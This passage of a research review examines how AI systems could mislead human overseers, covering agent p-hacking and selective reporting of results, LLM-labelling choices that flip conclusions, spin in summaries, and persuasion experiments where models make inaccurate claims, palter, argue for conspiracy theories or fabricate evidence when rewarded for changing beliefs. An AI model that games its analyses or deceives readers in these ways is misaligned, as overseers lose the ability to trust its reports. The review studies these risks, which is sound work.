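The agents' records show that the two sides had almost identical results after one round. Their results diverged as the agents saw estimates and decided what to try next, and their final choices widened the gap further. In one case, two agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same small negative estimate. The one that believed immigration weakens support treated the estimate as a finding, while the other suspected that differences between countries explained it and added controls. Either response could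 be good statistics, which is why most of the reports passed methodological review.

Neither these beliefs nor a request for a "compelling, defensible finding" gives a model much reason to refuse, so a developer can't rely on refusals to prevent this kind of selection. A model has more reason to refuse an explicit request for it. Miao and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which agents inflated their estimates after a prompt bypassed their safeguards, while ordinary prompts, or a hint about the desired direction, produced only modest shifts. But *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites earlier work as showing that autonomous AI research systems p-hack frequently and without human direction.

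Alizadeh et al. (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found little effect from a biased prompt when they had two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, test the claim that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the claim in 2 of 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 5 of 20 with the biased one. For Codex, the counts were 3 and 4. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 20 runs per prompt, the study could easily have missed a real increase from 10% to 25%.

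The blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) describes a much larger effect in another comparison. When the prompt invited the agent to confirm a hypothesis, the share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%. According to the post, the agent ran the same statistics and changed only which results it reported. This account is second-hand and deserves less weight, but the behaviour it describes closely resembles spin in clinical trials.

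Agents can also mislead when nobody has hinted at a preferred answer. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a computer scientist named Jessica describes asking Claude Code, with little specific advice, to repeat the analysis in one of her papers with many variations. It summarized the results by the share of variations that were statistically significant. Statisticians warn against this because the variations aren't a random sample of anything. A reader who sees that an effect was "significant in 80% of analyses" might well think it has an 80% chance of being real. The mistake looks like a bad habit rather than an attempt to persuade, since nobody stood to gain from it.

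### When a language model labels the data

A model can also distort a study before the statistical analysis. Suppose the AI system in the invented case uses a language model to decide which programs contain a security hole. The training method has no effect, so 10% of programs have a hole both before and after it. But programs written after the training have more comments, and the labelling model misses more holes in heavily commented code. It catches 90% of the holes in the old programs and 60% in the new ones, so the measured rate falls from 9% to 6%. With a differently worded prompt, it might catch 90% in both, and the measured rate would stay at 9%.

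In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of choices made in using a large language model (LLM), whether deliberately or not. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With reasonable choices and no attempt to cheat, the most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the small models for about half. In most of these errors, the analysis missed a real effect.

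A researcher who wanted a particular answer could do far more damage by choosing among the tested models and a handful of paraphrased prompts. She could make 94.4% of nonexistent effects look significant, hide 98.1% of real effects, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of real effects. She would need only the patience to try the options and keep the one she liked, not persuasive skill.

Careful prompting doesn't offer much protection. Choices about prompts accounted for less than 1% of the variation in error risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain. Yet paraphrasing a prompt can easily produce a chosen result. These findings can both be true if no style of prompt is reliably better and each leads to errors on different hypotheses. Human labels help more. Using only 100 of them and no model labels gave a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels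 were mixed without a statistical correction.

Medical researchers limit this sort of freedom by registering their analysis before they have data. Registration works less well with language models, because a researcher can try prompts on an existing model first and then register the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then running the real analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so that researchers can't tune the prompt to that model before registering.

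Researchers tested whether false effects carry over from one language model to the next, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, it judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and it should have chosen the second day half the time. They ran 11 set-ups on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven set-ups had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on the first qualifying release, Grok 4.20.

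Part of this success may just reflect chance results that did not repeat. On the diary task, a false effect meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time across 100 pairs of days, and a model guessing at random would do that about 31% of the time. Thomas and her co-authors set this threshold low on purpose, to detect small shifts. The method should filter out chance results, which is a real benefit, but it would miss an error that successive models share.

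### Summaries and the detection of spin

Most readers will encounter models as summarizers, and a summary can overstate a finding by changing a few words. If the back-pain trial reported that "patients on the drug slept better", a model might write that "the drug improves sleep", which seems to apply to everyone, not just the patients in that trial.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for models as for human writers. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

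Models also pass on other people's spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Hye Sun Yun and colleagues tested 22 models on medical trial abstracts with and without spin. All of them were more susceptible to spin than human experts, and some of it carried over into the plain-language summaries they wrote. Yet the models could generally recognise spin when asked to, and suitable prompts reduced its effect. Similarly, the cancer clinicians in Boutron and colleagues' experiment trusted the method less but the treatment more when an abstract contained spin.

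Both studies predate the 2026 models used in the coding experiments, so their figures may not describe current systems. Progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee better summaries, though. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, which examined how models interpret statistical significance, found that newer and larger versions did not necessarily do better. Giving the models official guidance on p-values didn't help and may have made their interpretations worse.

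Models that can recognise spin could help readers catch it. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tests one step in this, deciding whether the outcome a paper reports is the one the trial set out to measure. The combined votes of three small open models were right on 90% of 2,496 pairs of outcomes. Their F1 score, which balances missed matches against false ones on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78. Older language models trained for this task had reached 0.87 to 0.90 on an easier version of the data.

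Answering "different" every time would have scored 79%, which makes the 90% less impressive. Based on the published figures, the combination caught about 93% of the pairs that differed and wrongly flagged about 21% of those that matched. Suppose an editor used it on 100 trials, 20 of which had switched outcomes. It would flag about 19 of those 20, but also about 17 of the other 80, so nearly half of its warnings would be false.

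Ajdovec and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. More than half of the explanations were useful, but about one in ten contained invented material. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and current models that are much larger might do better. Even without errors, this method would catch only switched outcomes, not spin in the wording.

### Weighing evidence

A model may also overstate a result because it misjudges how strong the evidence is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this with real hypotheses from three areas of biology, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, a model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

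The researchers score the answers in two ways. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

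A model can do well on one and badly on the other, as in this invented example:

| Hypothesis | True? | Stated probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.30 | 0.4900 |
| B | Yes | 0.20 | 0.6400 |
| C | No | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| D | No | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Both true hypotheses rank above both false ones, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the probabilities are poorly calibrated. They are much lower than the rate at which such hypotheses turn out to be true, so the Brier score is about 0.29, worse than assigning 50% to every hypothesis.

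Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a milder version of this problem. Their AUROCs were 0.752 and 0.737, but neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25. Like the invented model's, their probabilities were too low overall. Outside the benchmark, most guesses about a drug and a gene are probably wrong, so somewhat low probabilities may be sensible there. But telling the models that half of the hypotheses were true helped only modestly and made their rankings worse.

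The models understated the hypotheses overall, but they overreacted to individual results. Suppose a new result should double the odds that a hypothesis is true, moving a reader from 50% to 67%. A model that overreacts might quadruple the odds and arrive at 80%. If it then wrote a report around that one result, it would claim too much while stating exactly what it believed. (The benchmark didn't test how models write reports, so this link is a guess.)

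Training can fix much of the calibration problem. Igoe and colleagues trained several versions of a much smaller open model, using scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. The version with the best Brier score (0.177) had an AUROC of 0.820. When they trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, the calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses didn't. A developer could therefore make a system's confidence more trustworthy without making the system much better at biology.

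*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who fails to find the truth from one who lets something other than evidence shape the conclusion. A single overstated report could come from either. An overseer can learn more by comparing many reports, because a system that simply overreacts to striking results should do so whether or not it gains from them. If it mainly overstates the results that earn it a reward, that would suggest more than poor calibration. It still wouldn't prove that the system planned to mislead, since training that rewarded confident claims about those results could have produced the same pattern.

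## How persuasive language models are, and by what means

An overstated report does harm only if it changes what its reader believes or does. Most studies of how much language models can change beliefs have had them argue about politics with members of the public. That setting is very different from peer review, but the experiments are large enough to separate the effects of the different things that make a model persuasive.

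### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a model that tries to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. Ratings can also change for other reasons, such as the ten minutes participants just spent thinking about the issue. So researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation, and compare the two groups' final ratings.

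Suppose both groups start at an average of 40 on the agreement scale. The people who talked with the model end at 53 and the control group ends at 43, so the model's effect is 10 percentage points. This doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. The model may have moved everyone by 10 points, or one person in five by 50.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), with 19 models, 707 political issues and 42,357 people in the United Kingdom, who took part 76,977 times in total. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6 for reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

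The researchers varied several features of the models and their instructions. In the table below, "post-training" means the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
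| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of developers' own models | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger.

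The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. With its replies selected this way, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

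The gain from this method depends on how much the candidates differ. If their persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the reward model ranked them perfectly, the best of 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Making the candidates more varied could therefore help much more than writing more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' own models gained less because their replies were more alike.

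Personal information helped little. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and in some experiments also details such as age and party. No method of using this information added more than one point. Every model could read and respond to what the participant wrote during the conversation, so the experiments tested only the value of a profile supplied in advance. The small effect therefore doesn't count against the premise that convincing people takes skill at modelling their doubts.

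The instructions given to the model mattered more. Each model received one of eight prompts, including a basic one that only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The prompt to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic prompt. Two strategies from political psychology, deep canvassing (drawing out a person's views before arguing) and moral reframing (tying a position to the person's own values), did worse than the basic prompt. They may work better when a human uses them.

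### Information density

The most persuasive prompts also produced the highest information density, the researchers' term for the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The March 2025 GPT-4o averaged more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

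The researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, so the prompts could have changed something else that persuaded people. But the number of claims and persuasiveness also rose together when the researchers made other changes. For example, the reward model increased both in the open models, and increased both by less in the developers' own models. Across all the experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness.

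Many of the additional claims were wrong. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. Given the claim counts, participants probably received at least twice as many accurate claims per conversation under the information prompt than under other prompts, and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

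The same trade-off appeared in training. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. In the open models, using the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, but training them to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9 points and hardly changed their persuasiveness. So training on persuasive material doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The loss may come from selecting whatever changes minds, which a company would also do if it rewarded a research system each time a reader accepted its conclusions.

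Inaccurate claims could themselves make a model more persuasive, or they could be a by-product of making more claims. To test this, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, which could easily be chance). This fits the by-product explanation, but the test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that fabricated most of its evidence might be more or less persuasive. A comparison of all the conditions provides somewhat stronger evidence for the by-product explanation. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones added to persuasion.

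In conversations with the combination of model, prompt and training that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points. The models in these conversations made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

### Against debaters and canvassers

If models persuade by supplying information, they should have an advantage over people, who type more slowly and remember less. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants weren't told whether they were talking with a person or a model.

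The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
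|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them read the AI's instructions and talk with the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

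The coached debaters tied with an AI held to human speed and length. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the uncoached debaters averaged 54 words and 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead).

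Additional claims also seem to bring diminishing returns. Removing the limits added about 25 claims and 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.3 in the earlier study. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is rough.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The debaters' 54% increase was 1.6 claims, which implies that they made only about 4.6 per conversation after coaching. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters made up for the difference of about seven claims by choosing better ones or explaining them better, which a count of claims doesn't measure.

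Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. But Claude clearly raised donations more than the canvassers did, with a plausible difference of 11 to 18 pence.

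Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on a new donation was detectable after four and a half months. Fading matters less when someone acts at once, as the head of research would if she had an hour to decide.

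### Whether manipulative tactics help

Facts and evidence may not be a model's most effective means of persuasion if it also manipulates. In the Google DeepMind experiments described earlier, Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal, with or without instructions to manipulate. A control group read one-sided information on cards instead of talking with a model.

The experiments covered choices as well as opinions. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy task, they could sign a petition or donate to a campaign group. The funds, supplements and groups were fictitious, so participants couldn't check the model's claims about them elsewhere.

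In the policy task, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour, and both did better than the cards on most measures.

The answer was less clear in the other tasks. When instructed to manipulate, the model more often strengthened participants' existing leanings in finance and more often reversed their preferences in health. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening health preferences. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in the policy task, so we can't tell whether the cues produced these differences or whether the instructions changed the model's arguments in some other way.

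In policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't show what effect each cue had. For example, a model may appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

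### What carries over to science

In the political experiments, the most effective instruction was to present relevant facts and evidence, which is also what a good paper does. A system trained to write informative papers could therefore become more persuasive without any practice in manipulation. It would then also have an effective way to mislead readers who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This supports the argument's third premise, that skill at convincing experts is much of what a system needs to mislead an overseer, but only if the overseer judges claims as these participants did.

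Most participants were laypeople judging issues outside their expertise. A specialist in code security would recognise some false claims about security holes, and finding one might make her distrust the rest of the report. The 2026 experiments provide slight evidence of this, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But people who know more than other members of the public are still far from expert, so we can infer little about peer reviewers from this difference. The experiments also concerned policies, on which people can reasonably differ because of their values, whereas the question of whether a training method reduces security holes has a correct answer, and a reader can ask for the data.

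The AI's advantage in speed would matter less in a paper. The debaters had to write every message during the conversation and couldn't paste in prepared answers, but human authors have months to gather facts, and page limits restrict how many they can include. An AI system might keep more of its advantage when a reviewer questions it directly, because it could answer each objection at length within seconds.

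The head of research knows the subject, like a peer reviewer, but has little time, like the participants. In the political experiments, the AI made about 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. If the system's eight-page report contained 150 checkable claims and she had an hour to check them, she would have 24 seconds for each. Her expertise would help her choose which claims to examine, but she would have to take most of the others on trust.

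## Whether skill at arguing for truths carries over to falsehoods

Researchers have used conspiracy theories and quiz questions to test whether language models argue as well for falsehoods as for truths. The third premise of the argument, that skill at convincing experts is much of the skill needed to mislead an overseer, depends on the answer. The political experiments can't provide it, because a policy isn't simply true or false.

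### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as one about the assassination of President Kennedy. Participants rated how likely the theory was to be true, from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Each person then chatted with GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

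The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different version of the model. In one, they used a copy that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to refuse almost no requests, and they allowed it to lie and invent evidence.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained not to refuse | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
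| Ordinary | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

When allowed to lie, the retrained model raised people's belief about as much as it lowered it, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, so OpenAI's safety training gave little protection. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models refuse requests to argue for falsehoods far more often.

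The averages don't show how the size of the shifts differed. The retrained model shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Smaller shifts were more common among people who heard the case for the theory. Large shifts matter to an overseer because she usually has to make a decision rather than adjust a rating. If she starts at 50 and won't approve a method until she reaches 90, only a shift of at least 40 points will change her decision.

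Participants showed little sign of noticing that the model was misleading them. They rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favor. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model seemed more agreeable when it argued for them.

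After the chat, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and another AI then rebutted its false claims. With the retrained model, belief ended up 5.8 points below where it had started, so the correction more than undid the harm. But the correcting AI stepped in within minutes and could see the whole conversation and the first AI's instructions, whereas an overseer misled by a report often has nobody to tell her that it misled her.

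### What accurate claims could still do

Telling the model to be accurate seems to have removed most of its power to mislead, since belief rose by only 4.8 points. The instruction also made its claims more accurate than the ordinary model's. An automated fact-checker rated them 90 out of 100 when the model argued for a theory, up from 77 without the instruction, and 91 when it argued against one, up from 89.

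Part of the fall, however, came from the model not doing what it was told. In about 15% of the conversations in which it should have argued for a theory, it didn't really do so. It often began with the case for the theory and then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.8, belief in the other 85% must have risen by about:

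(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) / 0.85 ≈ 8.2 points

The paper appears to misdescribe this result. It says that, when the model complied, the instruction reduced the model's effect by 67% compared with the ordinary model and by 58% compared with the retrained one. These are almost certainly the percentages of the effect that remained. A 67% reduction from 11.9 would leave about 4 points, which is less than the average that includes the failed conversations. But 67% of 11.9 and 58% of 13.7 are both about 8.0. This also fits the paper's estimate that arguments for a theory, when the model complied, were 3.2 points less effective than arguments against one, since 11.2 − 3.2 = 8.0.

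If this reading is right, GPT-4o kept about two thirds of its ability to mislead when it had to stick to accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with accurate claims paltering, and give examples such as emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context. They also infer that the model could identify which of its usual claims were false, since it avoided them when told to. This supports the premise for paltering in particular, because the model had to choose and frame true evidence, as an honest author does, although truth still had a modest advantage.

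The same pattern appeared without the instruction. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, the retrained model raised belief in the theory it argued for by 13.4 points, and the ordinary model by 9.7. This comparison is weaker evidence, because theories with many suggestive true facts behind them may be both easier to defend accurately and easier to believe.

Conspiracy theories may also make paltering unusually easy. Believers in a plot against Kennedy have spent decades collecting odd but true details that a model can repeat. An AI system reporting on a new training method has only its own experimental results, so it may have few misleading truths to choose from. It could create more by running extra tests and omitting the failures, but that requires access to the experiments rather than skill at argument.

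### A quiz with correct answers

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared true and false persuasion within the same conversation. The 1,242 American participants either took a ten-question quiz or tried to influence the quiz takers' answers by text chat. In some chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human persuader. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to push the quiz taker towards the correct answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans could each win a £10 bonus.

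Some questions tested general knowledge, and others paired a correct answer with an invented one. One was whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh", who never existed, had no written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. The persuaders couldn't know those answers either, so the researchers gave them the recent trend instead.

Claude got people to choose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time when it was being truthful and 45.7% of the time when it was being deceptive. Comparing these rates favors truthful persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% of the questions right, so most people would have chosen the correct answer anyway. It is fairer to compare how far each persuader moved accuracy from that baseline.

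| Persuader | Change in accuracy when pushing towards the correct answer (points) | Change when pushing towards the wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Humans | +7.8 | −7.8 |

Claude lowered accuracy slightly more than it raised it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference reversed when Schoenegger and colleagues removed 12 questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly on their own. Claude then raised accuracy by 15.3 points and lowered it by 10.9 points. Answers to the removed questions had little room to improve, which had made truthful persuasion look weaker than it was.

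People were also harder to mislead on easy questions. When the researchers removed those questions, Claude's success rate with wrong answers rose from 45.7% to 50.2%. Knowing the answer seems to help people resist a good argument against it, which is mildly reassuring about expert readers. But Claude often misled quiz takers even though they knew their partner might be unhelpful. They had at most three minutes per question and weren't allowed to search the web.

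Both studies show that the same model can argue effectively for truths and for falsehoods, but not that it uses the same ability for both. If it does, models that are better at honest persuasion should also be better at misleading, and checking this requires comparing many models.

### Comparing fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison of fifteen models on nine automated tests offers such a check. One test, False Claim, gives a model a factual question and a wrong answer. The model writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer, using a set strategy such as an appeal to authority. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the paragraph and answers the question. The score is how often GPT-4.1 mini gives the wrong answer, over 120 questions and 11 strategies.

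At first glance, honest and misleading argument seem to be almost opposite skills. More capable models tended to score lower on False Claim (rank correlation −0.57) but clearly higher on all but one of the tests of rational persuasion. A model's rank on False Claim was also negatively correlated with its rank on the other reliable tests (−0.26 on average).

But capable models scored low mainly because they declined to argue for false claims. Few of them refused openly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, almost never did, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting both refusals and corrections, models declined in anywhere from 12% of paragraphs, for EXAONE 4.0.1, a mid-sized model from LG, to 84%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

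When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If its corrections never persuaded the listener, its score over all paragraphs would be about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A model that declined 12% of the time and succeeded in 63% of its real attempts would score 55%, so it would look much more dangerous despite being worse at arguing for false claims.

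When declined attempts were excluded, False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38, and its ranking of models became similar to the rankings for rational persuasion. This is the best evidence so far that models that are better at honest argument also tend to be better at misleading people.

The evidence has several weaknesses, though. The models determined which paragraphs counted. A capable model may support only the false claims it can't easily recognise as false, and the listener may also find those claims easier to believe. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% would then partly reflect easier questions. GPT-4.1 mini was both the listener and the judge of which paragraphs supported the claim, so it may have excluded some weak attempts that a person would have counted. A small model that reads one paragraph is also a poor stand-in for a head of research, or even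 for an ordinary person.

The broader contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation is uncertain too. The five reliable tests of rational persuasion correlated fairly well with one another (0.56 on average), while the three tests of manipulation hardly correlated with one another or with the other tests. Across all pairs of tests of the same type, the average correlation was 0.45. But this was one of 18 ways in which Dementaviciute and colleagues grouped the eight tests. The p-value was 0.036 before they corrected for the number of groupings and 0.39 afterwards, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

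The tests are also least informative about the most advanced models, which matter most. Among the five most advanced, the average correlation between tests was zero when refusals counted as failures. Much of the agreement across all fifteen models comes from small ones that do badly at nearly everything.

Another possible explanation for the link is general capability, rather than any skill at persuasion. A model that knows more and writes more clearly will probably do better at both honest and misleading argument. When False Claim was scored on real attempts, the models ranked largely by capability. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare equally capable models that differ in how well they argue for truths.

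The argument's conclusion may hold whether the ability to mislead comes from persuasive skill or general capability. If general capability is enough, a system useful for research will be able to mislead people even if nobody trains it to persuade. But the source of the ability affects what a developer can do about the danger. Having people write the reports and never training the system to convince anyone could reduce the danger if it comes from persuasive skill, but would achieve little if it comes from general capability.

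### Does honest training make a better misleader?

A model could argue well for both truths and falsehoods even if practice at one didn't improve the other. The premise doesn't strictly require that practice carry over, because a model could have acquired both abilities in its initial training. But the worry about AI researchers becomes more serious if years of training systems to write convincing papers would also make them steadily better at misleading.

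No published experiment seems to have trained a model only on honest scientific argument and then measured how well it could mislead. The closest is *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to imitate about 1,000 arguments on harmless topics, after removing 280 deceptive ones. The model then talked with simulated users who doubted various claims, but it was not told to persuade anyone.

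After the training, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of these conversations, up from 23%. The rate for claims in favour of undermining human control rose from 25% to 33%. So training a model on honest arguments can lead it to argue for falsehoods, even when nobody asks it to.

But Chang and colleagues measured how often the model tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded. Each training example consisted of a claim followed by an argument for it, so the model may simply have learned to argue for whatever claim came up. The original model tended to give both sides, while the trained one often took a definite stance, which looks more like a change in willingness than in ability. This change may not require practice at argument, since another copy, trained on harmful answers to users' questions rather than on persuasive arguments, argued for conspiracy theories still more often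 (70%). The researchers didn't test a copy trained on harmless, non-persuasive text, which would have shown whether any further training has a similar effect.

Some evidence suggests that training a model on arguments can improve its skill at persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing. They then trained it further on arguments from the same collection, and had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. The extra training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect. The study can't show whether the skill carries over to falsehoods, because the issues were mostly matters of opinion.

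*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that a small model trained to persuade one simulated listener also became more persuasive to two others that weren't used in its training. Some of what a model learns about persuasion therefore isn't specific to one listener, but this result doesn't show whether it also applies regardless of whether the claim is true.

### When training rewards only belief

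The effect of rewarding persuasion without requiring honesty is much clearer. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The model had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict, and its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved.

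With a juror who started with only a 10% belief in conviction, one of the models raised that belief to 59% on average before the training and to 96% afterwards. But it also invented more evidence, going from about one made-up claim per case to more than six. The trained model also fabricated more when it had to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks that were not part of the training.

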